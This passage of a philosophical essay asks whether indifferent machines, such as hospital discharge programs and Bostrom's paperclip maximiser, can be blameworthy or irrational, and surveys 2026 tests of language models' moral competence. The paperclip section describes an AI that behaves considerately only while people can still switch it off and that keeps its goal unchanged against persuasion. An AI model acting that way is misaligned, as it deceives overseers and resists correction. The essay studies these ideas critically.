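On Levy's view, version 2 would almost certainly not be blameworthy. The program has no intentions, so its discharge has none of the content that would justify blame. It might be blameworthy if its notes expressed real judgements, because it would then in some sense recognise a moral reason and give it no weight. That depends on whether one can make a moral judgement without being at all moved by it, which internalists deny.

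On Scanlon's view, one might expect version 2 to be an obvious target. "It treats my injury as no reason" sounds like an accurate description of what it does to the woman. Suppose its score is ten points for each free bed:

*S* = 10*b*

where *b* is the number of beds it frees. A programmer now adds the number of hours, *h*, that discharged patients are likely to spend lying on the floor, but gives those hours no weight:

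*S* = 10*b* + 0*h*

The new program makes exactly the same discharges as the old one, so it would be very strange if the added term made it blameworthy. This holds even though the new program might seem to fit Scanlon's description better, because the injury now appears in the calculation and counts for nothing. If the old program already treated the injury as no reason because its score left the injury out, then a parking meter also treats the injury as no reason, since the woman's hip doesn't affect what it charges.

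We learn more from the same words when they describe a psychopath, because he treats many other things as reasons. He counts his own pain and the risk of getting caught against an act, and he would think it mattered if somebody injured him. He can also consider whether another person's injury should count, and decide that it shouldn't. A careless nurse may never consider this, but he is able to. When people like these give someone's injury no weight, it shows something about their view of what matters. Version 2 has no view of what matters, so the injury's absence from its score is not a stance.

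Version 2 writes in its notes that the discharge is wrong, so one could object that it does state a view. But if the notes are its view, it holds that the woman's injury *does* count, and the critic would have to say that the program rejects a reason it accepts in its only statement on the subject. If a human being did this, we might call it hypocrisy and look at his conduct to learn what he really thinks. But version 2's notes and discharges come from separate calculations, and there is no reason to suppose that either reveals what the program really thinks.

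The successor that wanted empty beds would be harder to excuse. It would learn, plan and compare considerations, much as the con man does. If it could also ask whether a patient's injury should matter, and still treated the injury as irrelevant, Scanlon's description might literally apply to it. Anyone defending the machine would then need an excuse other than its lack of feeling.

### Goals that somebody else chose

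One possible defence is that the machine's goals are not its own. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, says responsibility requires agents to control what they do, intend it, and know what harm will follow. He argues that machines fail the control condition even if they choose their actions, because their designers fixed the beliefs and desires behind those choices. He compares the machine to a person under covert manipulation, whom we would normally excuse.

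An obvious reply is that psychopaths did not choose their desires either. Genes and upbringing shape everybody, and most of us are still responsible for what we do. Courtenage can answer that nobody arranged the psychopath's desires to get something out of him, whereas the hospital wanted to free up beds and obtained a program that would do so. This difference is probably not decisive, because a machine that acquired the same desires by accident would be no better able to resist them.

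The comparison with manipulation also wrongly implies that version 2 had preferences of its own to override. A manipulator bypasses a person's own judgement and gets him to do what he would not otherwise have chosen. Version 2 would not have chosen anything before the hospital gave it a goal. The managers did not corrupt an innocent agent, so version 2 doesn't need the excuse that a manipulated person needs.

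The defence from assigned goals also weakens as designers specify less. Courtenage concedes that a future machine with a sufficiently abstract and general design might have enough freedom for us to hold it responsible. A hospital might tell a program only to "run the ward well" and leave it to work out what that involves. If the program came to treat frail patients as a nuisance, the managers could hardly say they had chosen that attitude, although they could still be at fault for installing the program. Courtenage makes a separate exception for companies, which are also artificial and have purposes their founders gave them, but act through human members who can make free choices.

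The fairness of punishment also differs between the two cases. Shaw suggests that a reasonable doubt about whether psychopaths can understand morality should exempt them from punishment, since punishing people who are not responsible would harm them unjustly. If version 2 feels nothing and wants nothing, punishing it cannot harm it unjustly. Punishing it would still be pointless. A fine might deter a selfish psychopath who feels no guilt, because he wants to keep his money, but version 2 has no money and no wish to keep any. If the hospital wants different discharge decisions, it can edit the score.

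So one could excuse psychopaths and machines for quite different reasons. Nerantzi's comparison is most useful against people who rely on one reason for both. Anyone who says that machines cannot be responsible *because* they lack moral emotions should explain why the law holds psychopaths responsible. Anyone who accepts that psychopaths are responsible cannot exempt machines only because they lack those emotions. As Nerantzi acknowledges, they can still point to consciousness, sentience or self-government, which psychopaths have and existing machines may not.

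### Bad character without accountability

The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two "faces" of responsibility. An act is *attributable* to someone if it expresses his character or values, so that we can think worse of him for it. He is *accountable* for it if other people can rightly demand better of him and hold it against him when he falls short. This sense of "accountable" is much more demanding than the one Floridi and Sanders apply to programs.

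Usually a person is responsible in both senses or in neither, but psychopaths may be an exception. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* applies the distinction to them and finds them clearly responsible in the attributability sense. A psychopath who cheats a widow out of her savings acts from greed and contempt, and these are his own traits. Watson could accept this and still doubt that the psychopath is accountable, because a demand for better treatment assumes that the person facing it can recognise it as more than a threat or an inconvenience.

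This suggests that some of the dispute over psychopaths is unnecessary. One can agree with Scanlon that the psychopath's attitude is bad and share Watson's doubt that there is any point in demanding that he take our interests seriously. Some disagreement remains, though. Levy argues that psychopaths cannot fully intend harm to a person, and if he is right, their acts express something less bad than an ordinary murderer's contempt. That would affect what we can attribute to them as well as what they have to answer for.

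Version 2 is not accountable, because it cannot recognise a demand. If the woman's daughter complains, a program of this sort could produce a moving apology and discharge another frail patient the next morning. The discharges are not attributable to version 2 either. They follow from a fixed feature that explains how it treats every patient, but that is not enough to give it a character, since it prefers beds only in the sense that its score goes up. The daughter can hold the managers accountable, because they can understand her complaint and decide to take the program off the ward.

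Watson's distinction would matter most for the successor. If it really wanted empty beds, its conduct would express something it valued. We could then think badly of it in much the way we think badly of the psychopath, even if it was no more capable than version 2 of understanding the daughter's complaint.

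## Whether an indifferent agent is making a mistake

Suppose engineers built the successor to version 2, the machine that really wants empty beds. It sends the woman with the new hip home, knowing what will probably happen to her. We could think badly of this machine, but it is less clear that it has made a mistake. It believes nothing false about her, and it got the empty bed it wanted.

Some philosophers think that moral requirements are requirements of reason, so an indifferent agent that ignores them is reasoning badly. Others think that an agent can be thoroughly bad without making any error. Which view is right affects what a critic can say about an indifferent machine, and whether we should expect a very intelligent one to correct itself.

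### Villainy without inconsistency

Kant distinguished two kinds of imperative. A hypothetical imperative applies to someone only because of what he wants. If we advise a traveller to take a certain train because we think he is going home, we withdraw the advice when we learn he is going somewhere else. A categorical imperative applies regardless of what he wants. Moral judgements look categorical, because we don't withdraw "you shouldn't send her home" when the nurse tells us he doesn't care about her.

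In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Foot accepted that we use "should" in these two ways but denied that this gives morality any special authority over reason. Etiquette also has rules that apply whatever we want. One is that an invitation in the third person must be answered in the third person, even if the person answering thinks the rule is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room does not apologise on hearing that the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care. Yet nobody thinks the member must be irrational if he ignores the rule.

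Defenders of Kant say that morality is inescapable in some further way, and that we *have to* do what it demands. Foot considers three senses of "have to" and finds that none is what they mean. A man has to go along if strong men drag him, someone with a bad cold has to stay in bed or get worse, and a nurse has to make her rounds because she has accepted the job. Foot suggests that Kant's defenders may be reporting a feeling that strict moral teaching has left in them, as people can feel that they are falling without believing it.

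Foot concludes that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". He is not inconsistent in breaking a moral rule, because he never accepted it. He can also consistently want other people not to do to him what he plans to do to them. He would be irrational if he defeated his own purposes, but he can act immorally without doing that. Foot allows that he may be mistaken in a more ordinary way, because selfishness can spoil the selfish person's own life.

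The successor fits this description even better than a man does, since it has no life that selfishness could spoil. Foot's comparison with etiquette shows that indifference does not exempt anyone from a rule, because the smoking-room rule binds even a member who doesn't care about it. But she does not say which things the rules of morality cover. A dog that wanders into the smoking room breaks no rule, and a defender of the machine can still argue that moral rules don't apply to the machine either.

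Foot was not very worried that her account may seem to make morality depend on what people happen to care about. She pointed out that during the siege of Leningrad only the citizens' loyalty protected each of them from the Germans, and suggested that moral people might see themselves as volunteers fighting for liberty and justice. Such volunteers can oppose a machine that doesn't share their cause, even if they can't show that it is making a mistake.

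Philippa Foot later changed her mind about whether moral judgements give people reasons (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Philippa Foot*, 2018). According to a passage in the forum thread *Furthering Philippa Foot*, she explained that she had taken for granted a "more or less Humean" theory, on which reasons depend on desires. Her later theory is harder to apply to a machine than her 1972 view because it ties moral defects to the human way of life.

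### What we can say to an invader

Foot accepted that the moral "should" applies to indifferent agents but denied that reason requires them to obey it. The philosopher Gilbert Harman denied that it even applies to at least some of them in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), published in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (Harman, 2015). He thinks we make *inner judgements*, such as that someone ought not to have done something or was wrong to do it, only about people we suppose can be motivated by moral considerations.

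Harman imagines intelligent beings from outer space who land on Earth and have no concern for human life or happiness. The fact that an action would injure one of us gives them no reason to avoid it. He finds it odd to say that these beings ought not to attack us, or that it would be wrong of them to do so. We would resist them and judge them to be terrible enemies whom we should repel or even destroy.

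Harman also gives a human example, a contented employee of a company of murderers who has learned since childhood to respect its members and despise everyone else. He is on his way to kill a bank manager called Ortcutt. If we told him that he ought not to, he would laugh. We could give him a reason to stop by pointing out that the police might catch him, but not by talking about Ortcutt. Harman thinks we can call the man a criminal and an enemy, and can even say that what he does is wrong, but not that it is wrong *of him*.

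Behind these examples is a theory of what "ought" means. Harman treats the moral "ought" as a relation among four things:

Ought(*A*, *D*, *C*, *M*)

On this account, "*A* ought to do *D*" means roughly that, given *A*'s motivating attitudes *M* and certain considerations *C*, the best reasons support *A* doing *D*. If *A* is the successor and *M* is its desire for empty beds, the formula implies that it ought to send the woman home. A doctor who says that the successor ought to keep the woman is relying on a different *M*, a concern for patients that the doctor shares with her listeners. The doctor implies that the successor has this concern too, which is false.

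Harman distinguishes this moral "ought" from three others, all of which apply easily to the successor. It ought to finish its list by nine, in the sense that we expect it to. It ought to start with the patients who leave without a fuss, because that empties beds efficiently. And it ought not to be the case that frail women go home and fall alone. We use this last "ought" to evaluate a state of affairs rather than a choice. Harman credits Thomas Nagel with observing that we wouldn't say a hurricane ought not to have killed fifty people merely because the deaths were terrible, but might say so if the authorities had failed to evacuate them. The original version 2 is like the hurricane in this respect. Her going home ought not to have happened, and it was the managers who ought to have prevented it.

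Harman's evidence is mostly about how sentences sound. The sentence "Hitler ought not to have ordered the extermination of the Jews" sounds too weak to him. He thinks this is because Hitler had put himself beyond the reach of the moral considerations we would appeal to, not because the crime was so enormous, since the same sentence about Stalin sounds less odd if we imagine Stalin agonising over his decision. But many people hear nothing wrong with the sentence about Hitler, except that it leaves a great deal unsaid. Most would also say that the visitor from another planet who found the woman on her floor and walked away ought to have helped. In later work Harman used a version with invulnerable Martians to test whether someone is intuitively a relativist, so he evidently did not expect everyone to hear these sentences as he did.

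He also assumes, without argument, that Kant was wrong and that reason alone can't supply motives. Someone who disagrees need not accept the rest.

### Starting from what the agent wants

Bernard Williams did argue for something close to this assumption in *Internal and external reasons* (1979). On the internal reading, "A has a reason to do it" is true only if doing it would serve one of A's motives, whereas on the external reading it can be true whatever A's motives are. Williams thinks only internal claims about reasons are ever true.

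Williams's internal reading allows for more reasons than it first appears to. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. Williams says the man has no reason to drink it, although he thinks he does. On this reading, false beliefs don't create reasons, and people can have reasons they don't know about. An agent's motives include loyalties, projects and patterns of emotion as well as desires, and deliberation can change them. A nurse who imagined the woman's night on the floor more vividly might find that he wanted to keep her in. When we tell someone he has a reason to be kinder, we are often hoping that he has a motive like this.

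Williams illustrates the external reading with the story of Owen Wingrave, whose family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors did, although he hates everything about military life. Williams argues that a reason must be something a person could act on, so if the family are right, Owen must be able to recognize this reason and be moved by it through correct deliberation. Persuading him with a stirring speech that proved nothing would not be enough. But Owen has no motive from which such deliberation could begin. If he had one, the family's claim would also be true on the internal reading. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, argues that readers have universally misunderstood this argument, and that it is perplexingly weak on the standard interpretations.

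The successor has an internal reason to keep the woman in, because if she breaks her other hip, she will come back and occupy a bed for weeks. That reason disappears if she is likely to die before anyone finds her, since she would then need no bed. Nothing else the machine wants gives it a reason to keep her. Imagining her night on the floor more vividly wouldn't help, because imagination can change what an agent wants only if the agent already has a motive it can draw on.

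According to Williams, we can call a person inconsiderate, cruel, selfish or imprudent, or say that things would be nicer if he were different, without implying that he has any reason to change. But once it is clear that none of his motives supports our claim that he has such a reason, we can't go on calling him irrational. Williams calls that suggestion "bluff", and says that the trouble with an egoist is not usually irrationality. Most of the criticisms he allows apply to the successor, but "selfish" doesn't, because it gains nothing from the beds.

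### What a rationalist would have to show

For Kant, once I know by reason alone that something is right, that knowledge gives me a reason to do it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) presents this as the view Williams resists. In her reply to Williams, Korsgaard, whose standard for agents none of the hospital programs could meet, agrees that a reason must be able to move a rational person. But people are not always rational, so we can't tell whether a consideration that fails to move someone is a reason for them until we know what reason requires. Williams is right if it requires only that we pursue our existing aims efficiently, but whether it requires more is disputed.

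This reply blocks Williams's argument but doesn't show that reason requires more. Nagel tried to show that it does in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). A man who knows he will be in pain next month has a reason to prevent it now, even if he feels no concern about it today. Nagel thinks the man could deny this only by treating the present as the only real time. Similarly, someone who sees no reason to prevent another person's pain fails to recognise himself as just one person among others who are equally real.

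Another argument, from Alan Gewirth, is that an agent can be consistent only if it respects the basic rights of other agents. The usual explanation is that every agent needs freedom and well-being to act, so it must claim them for itself, and it then has no ground for refusing the same claim to anyone else. Myers and Everett (2026) mention this argument in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* because someone has applied it to AI. If the argument is right, mild constraints on AI systems might be enough to make them converge on a shared morality.

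Neither argument obviously applies to the successor. It would protect the electricity and the access to the patient list that it needs, but protecting something is different from claiming a right to it. A wolf can defend a carcass without supposing that other wolves owe it respect. Nagel starts from an agent that cares what happens to itself and argues that it should extend this concern to others. The successor cares only about emptying beds. If it recognised that it was one of many equally real agents, it could generalise its own concern only to the conclusion that everybody has a reason to empty beds.

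Korsgaard's approach is more promising, because it starts from the ability to step back from one's desires. Suppose the successor could ask whether empty beds were worth having. A rationalist would then have to show that any acceptable answer must also give weight to the woman. Philosophers have not shown this about human beings to general satisfaction, and the machine would be a harder case, since it doesn't already care about anybody. If the machine were a crude bed-counter that could not step back at all, the rationalist could not call it irrational either, because something that can't consider its reasons is no more irrational than a thermostat. So on this view, the most reflective machine is the most open to the charge of irrationality.

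### The orthogonality thesis

If the rationalists were right, we might hope for machines to become moral simply by becoming intelligent enough. Many people who worry about AI reject that hope because of the *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom put forward under that name in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that an agent could in principle have "more or less any final goal" whether it was stupid, brilliant or at more or less any level in between. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

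The two uses of "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. An intelligent mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis claims less than people often think. It concerns what is possible in principle, so it doesn't imply that we could easily give a powerful machine whatever goal we liked. Myers and Everett point out that it is also compatible with a correlation between intelligence and good behaviour, and there is growing evidence that among systems in use, the more capable ones agree better with people's moral intuitions. Myers and Everett attribute this largely to developers' deliberate safety work. They also quote Stuart Armstrong, who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it began feeding the hungry.

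The orthogonality thesis also leaves open whether the successor is making a mistake. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man might still be an excellent planner and so count as intelligent. Similarly, he says there could be moral facts that would motivate anybody who fully understood them, but a brilliant planner might lack the faculty needed to do so. A rationalist can therefore accept the thesis and still hold that some highly intelligent machines would be deeply unreasonable.

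Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act would support the thesis, since learning more would then never be enough to change a machine's goals. But Bostrom doesn't rely on this view, because even if moral beliefs supplied some motivation, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override it.

### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's best-known illustration is an artificial agent whose only fundamental goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Suppose it can either buy scrap steel and make 1,000,000 clips, harming nobody, or strip the steel out of a working hospital, killing the patients, and make 1,000,001. If it ranks plans simply by the number of clips, it will strip the hospital to make one more. It knows that the patients will die, and may know more about their suffering than any doctor does, but this knowledge affects its decision only if their deaths affect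 the number of clips.

An indifferent machine might still spare the hospital, because people are likely to object. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that somebody will switch the machine off before it has made anything from the hospital's steel. The expected number of clips from taking the steel is then 0.9 × 1,000,001, or about 900,001, which is fewer than it would make from scrap, so it buys scrap. It would behave exactly as a considerate machine would for as long as people were able to stop it. This is a large part of why the example frightens people, and why good behaviour in a weak machine is little evidence of moral concern.

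Suppose someone tries to persuade the maximiser to care about the patients. It can follow the argument and predict that, if it cared about them, it would refuse to strip hospitals and would usually make fewer clips. Its present goal therefore gives it a reason not to change. Bostrom expects many agents to protect their final goals for this reason. He also describes exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a new final goal so that others will trust its promises, or one that already has a final goal of becoming compassionate. The maximiser could have the first motive, if trustworthy machines got more steel, but not the second.

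Foot, Harman and Williams would all deny that this agent is being irrational. Foot could call it a villain and Harman an enemy, but even these words assume that it is enough like a person to have beliefs and desires. Bostrom allows that a highly intelligent "optimization process" might be too alien to have a clear equivalent of either. Such a system would be closer to the original version 2 than to the successor, and perhaps the only criticism that would fit it is "dangerous".

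### Sorting pebbles

In a 2008 parable, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined creatures who care above all about sorting pebbles into correct heaps. They regard heaps of seven and thirteen as correct and heaps of eight and nine as incorrect. The correct heaps are the prime numbers, but the pebble-sorters have no such definition, and they quarrel over large heaps. They can still discover that a heap is incorrect, since a heap of 91 may look correct until somebody lays it out in seven rows of thirteen. Some of them expect that if they built a sufficiently intelligent AI, it would make only correct heaps. A human reader can see that the AI might understand their heaps perfectly and still not make any.

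Yudkowsky also argues in his essays on ethics that the pebble-sorters are not wrong about morality when they put all their efforts into heaps of thirteen. They are asking roughly which heaps are prime, not what is kind or fair, and they mostly answer correctly. Someone who doesn't care about pebbles isn't mistaken about them, whereas someone who thought a heap of 91 was correct would be mistaken by the pebble-sorters' own standard.

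On this view, the paperclip maximiser is in the same position. It calculates which action leads to the most paperclips, and is usually right. Yudkowsky would still say that it ought not to strip the hospital, because "ought", as we use it, concerns things like the patients' lives, and means the same when we talk about a machine. The maximiser could accept that this is true and strip the hospital anyway. Version 2 of the hospital program has the correct answer to the moral question in its notes, but its score measures something else.

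One can object that the pebble-sorters use "correct" much as we use "right", to decide what to do, to praise each other and to start wars. If they dismantled a hospital because its bricks formed a heap of the wrong size, and said that this was the right thing to do, most of us would feel that we disagreed with them, not that we were talking about different things. Yudkowsky could answer that we would be in conflict without contradicting each other, like two people who want the last seat on a train.

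That answer is plausible for pebble-sorters but harder to accept for humans. A slave-owner in Huckleberry Finn's town also cared about different things from us. If he was only answering a different question, we can't say he was wrong about slavery, as most people want to. Yudkowsky can say that the slave-owner shared enough of our standards that he would have changed his mind if he had reflected on them better. It is partly a question of psychology whether this is true of every slave-owner, or of the psychopaths who feel no worse about a victim than about a squashed bug. The paperclip maximiser is a clearer case because the inventor of the thought experiment gave it nothing in common with us.

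### Machines that reflect on their goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual argument for catastrophic risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people predict that a superintelligent machine would escape human control, they imagine something like a human mind, only much more capable. When they say that it could have any goal, which is the orthogonality thesis, they imagine a system that finds good ways to reach a given goal without ever reflecting on the goal itself. Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for the second kind of system but doubt it for the first, because humans can reflect on their goals. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether this was worth doing, and stop. It would be strange if an intellect far beyond ours could not do the same.

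They consider several ways out: intelligent agents may be unable to reflect on their goals, may be able to but not do it, may never revise their goals afterwards, or may revise them and not act on the result. They reply that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. They also ask how a machine could become a threat if it is instead intelligent only in the narrow sense. A superhuman chess program has no information about the world beyond its board, not even what the pieces look like.

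The human examples show that an intelligent agent can revise its goals, but the orthogonality thesis would be false only if sufficiently intelligent agents had to revise them in a moral direction. People also revise their goals by weighing them against other things they care about. The sand-counter has been hungry and bored and has probably had a friend, so when he asks whether counting is worthwhile, he has something to compare it with. The paperclip maximiser can ask the same question about paperclips, but it cares about nothing else, so it could still approve of its goal however long it reflected. A machine can also operate outside a narrow domain such as chess without questioning its own goals, as long as it understands other people's goals well enough to predict them, as a con man does.

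Müller and Cannon's argument is stronger against a careless picture of superintelligence, in which a machine understands everything about human life but can't understand the question of whether its own goal is worth pursuing. A generally intelligent machine would understand that question, but a rationalist must also claim that the right answer would motivate the machine.

The philosopher Leonard Dung rejects two arguments that a superintelligence would necessarily be moral. The first is that intelligence and moral reasoning depend on each other. Even if they do, intelligence can be separate from goals, because a machine might reason superbly about morality and use its conclusions only to predict how people will vote. The second argument is that there are moral facts, which a superintelligence would discover, and that sincere moral judgements motivate, as internalists hold. But the motivation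 might be as slight as the one-point deduction in the hospital's code, and a much stronger desire could outweigh it. A machine might also learn to predict our moral judgements without making any of its own. The second argument would therefore guarantee good conduct only if moral judgements brought overriding motivation and a superintelligence couldn't avoid making them, and few internalists claim either.

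### Which words still apply

A critic can call the successor morally deficient without refuting Williams, because on most of these views the machine could fall short of a moral standard without making a mistake. The critic should still choose words carefully, since the views allow different terms of criticism.

The table applies each view, sometimes by extension, to a machine like the successor. The machine is assumed to have beliefs and desires, with true beliefs about the facts and no desire that gives it a reason to spare the patient. "Cruel" here means ready to cause suffering without minding, since the machine takes no pleasure in it. Only the first row applies without dispute to versions 1 to 3, which have no desires.

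| Predicate | Foot in 1972 | Harman | Williams | Rationalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cruel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wicked | Yes | Yes | Yes, since the word need not imply that it had a reason to stop | Yes, if it could have recognised the reason it ignored |
| Unreasonable | No | No | No | Yes, if it can reflect on its reasons |
| Mistaken | No | No | No | Yes, about what it has reason to do |
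| "Ought not to have" | Yes, but this alone gives it no reason | No, only that it ought not to have happened | Left open, because he doesn't equate "ought" with having a reason | Yes, and it had a reason not to |

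## Moral judgement as a skill, and what tests of current systems show

Critics who call a machine morally stupid sometimes mean that it lacks judgement, not concern. Researchers can test for judgement without deciding what caring is, and they have run many such tests on language models since 2020. Some newer tests also measure whether a model acts on its own answers, which is relevant to concern.

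### Knowing rules and applying them

In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant describes judgement as the skill of telling whether a case falls under a rule. A doctor can know many excellent medical rules and still blunder because he doesn't see which of them fits the patient in front of him. More rules would not help, because he would need judgement to apply those too. Kant says that a lack of judgement is what people call stupidity, and that it has no cure. Examples can sharpen the skill, but he thought that people who lack the talent for it will always need them.

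Falk (2020), in *Artificial Stupidity*, uses Kant's theory to explain the errors of artificial agents. Someone with *stupidity of understanding* lacks the concepts to make sense of a situation, but can learn them. Someone with *stupidity of judgement* has the concepts but misapplies them, and learning more may make things worse, because every new concept is another one to misapply. Falk's main example is GoogLeNet, an image-recognition program that won a 2014 competition. It sorted pictures into 1,000 categories and was right about 93% of the time on pictures it had never seen. But people can easily fool such programs into giving absurd answers with high confidence by rotating an object or pasting two pictures together. The programs cannot detect that a picture belongs in none of their categories.

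Falk also takes a moral example from Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene*, where the knight of justice has an iron servant called Talus who thrashes lawbreakers. Talus treats every offence alike and knows nothing of mercy, so the knight has to stop him from killing everyone in a country they visit.

Version 1 of the hospital program merely lacks the concept of who will be at home, so by this distinction it isn't stupid in Kant's sense. Version 3 is a better example of such stupidity, because it applies a sensible idea strictly by age. It sends the frail man of seventy-nine home, but would keep a vigorous woman of eighty-one in hospital because she lives alone, even though her neighbour is a nurse. The hospital could add rules about frailty and neighbours, but if Kant is right, some later patient will always need judgement that the rules don't supply.

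Language models learn mostly from examples, which Kant thought could sharpen judgement, but learning this way doesn't show that they have judgement. The image classifier GoogLeNet also learned from examples, and it did well on them but failed on slightly odd pictures. Only tests can show whether a language model does better with moral cases.

### Four ways to fail

Suppose that a language model now runs the discharges. The notes on the woman with the new hip mention, among much else, that her sister used to visit every day and has just moved abroad. The model could go wrong in at least four ways:

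1. It misses the relevant fact, because it treats the line about the sister as family gossip.
2. It weighs the fact badly. It registers that she will be alone, but counts this for less than the trouble of finding another bed.
3. It judges rightly and doesn't act on the judgement. If a doctor asks, it answers that she should stay, and then it discharges her, as version 2 does.
4. It acts rightly for no moral reason. It keeps her in because its training happened to reward keeping anyone whose notes contain the word "hip".

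A devoted nurse could miss the line about the sister or misjudge its importance, so neither mistake is a sign of indifference. Acting against a correct judgement looks more like a lack of concern. The model that responds to the word "hip" doesn't harm this patient, but it would send home a woman in the same situation who had broken her shoulder instead.

### What most tests ask

A test that scores only the final answer can't distinguish these failures well. The survey *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, AAAI 2026) reviewed 69 papers that tested the ethical competence of language models. All but one evaluated the models' verdicts, and 52 compared answers with a reference standard, such as the opinions of experts or a crowd. Only 33 prompted the models to justify their answers, and three tested whether a model detects when it needs more information to reach a verdict.

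The survey's main criticism is that nearly all the papers used cases in which somebody had already picked out what matters. For example, the question "Should a hospital discharge a frail woman who has nobody at home?" already includes the morally relevant facts, so the model doesn't have to find them. By the survey's count, only one paper gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find the moral considerations in it. The survey also criticises marking answers against a single correct verdict, since reasonable people often disagree. It recommends testing whether a model's reasoning is good and its verdicts reasonable and consistent.

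Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with co-authors from Google DeepMind and several universities, made related proposals in a roadmap published in *Nature* in 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), which interviewed the philosopher and co-author Joshua May, the roadmap's central distinction is between moral *performance*, which is producing appropriate outputs, and moral *competence*, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. May does not think current systems are competent in this sense, though he thinks future ones might be.

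The roadmap names three difficulties in measuring moral competence. A model may be reproducing moral reasoning from its training data, which the roadmap calls the *facsimile problem*, so testers need cases it can't have seen. Moral questions also depend on many details at once. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Finally, moral norms vary between cultures, a difficulty that better test design can't remove.

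The point about details suggests testing a system by changing one fact at a time and seeing whether its answer changes when it should. In the hospital case, a tester could add a daughter who lives with the woman, which ought to matter, or move the discharge from Monday to Tuesday, which ought not to. Version 3 would fail if the tester changed the woman's age to seventy-nine. The improved version 3 might pass every time, so competence in the roadmap's sense doesn't require concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also mentions a stronger sense of competence that does require concern for others.

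*Position* (2026) identifies another gap, close to the one that interested Kant. It argues that researchers have made good progress in testing whether models share human moral priorities, but have paid much less attention to whether models can work out what those priorities require in practice. A model might rank patient safety above efficiency whenever asked, yet fail to recognize that keeping a particular patient safe means finding someone to check on her.

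### Picking out what matters

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested several skills separately. They gave moral cases to six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to members of the public. Both groups had to pick out the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why they mattered, reach an overall judgement and say what further information would help. Nearly 600 other people then chose the better of two answers on each skill.

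On twelve cases from earlier research, no model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five skills, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. The researchers then wrote twelve new cases without morally loaded language, hiding the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. On these cases, three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at picking out the relevant features, and none did significantly better.

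The size of this reversal is easier to see as a percentage. The study reports a coefficient β for each model, from which one can calculate the chance *p* that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest shortfall, with β falling from 0.14 on the old cases to −0.35 on the new ones. This is a real decline, but judges would still have preferred its answer on this skill in about 41% of comparisons, down from about 53%.

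The researchers also chose the best of several people's answers to each case, so the models weren't compared with an average person. This gave the humans an advantage in both experiments, so it can't explain why the models did worse in the second. In that experiment, professional philosophers did no better than the public on any skill, which casts some doubt on the judges. Perhaps training in philosophy doesn't improve moral judgement, or perhaps the judges couldn't recognise the improvement.

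The six models are also old by now. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They define *moral sensitivity* as the ability to identify the morally relevant features of a situation and use them as the basis for action. They asked each model to list the relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then added distractions such as an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated conversation, and asked again. A model that can identify the relevant features should give much the same list both times.

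The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but what the list was about apparently stayed mostly the same. The researchers measured how similar two lists were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Lists for the same case with and without distractions scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on average, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69.

This is encouraging evidence about distraction, but a model can give consistent answers that are wrong. If version 1 could list the features of a case, it would leave out the woman's empty flat with or without a story about a lost cat in the notes. The researchers acknowledge that a model giving the same generic answer to everything would get a perfect score, and they rely on earlier studies to show that models handle the undistracted cases well. They also say that success at analysing written cases doesn't establish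 competence in practice.

### Weighing it

MoReBench is the largest test of how models reason about moral cases. Moral philosophers wrote detailed checklists for it of what a good answer should include. Models did worse than many people expected. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, they met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning. Models apparently learn to avoid offensive conclusions more easily than they learn to argue for good ones.

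Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think these scores are unfair to the models. The philosophers had written checklists, whereas the models had written essays. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write checklists too, three leading models covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' considerations. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' checklists broke the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting those checklists raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

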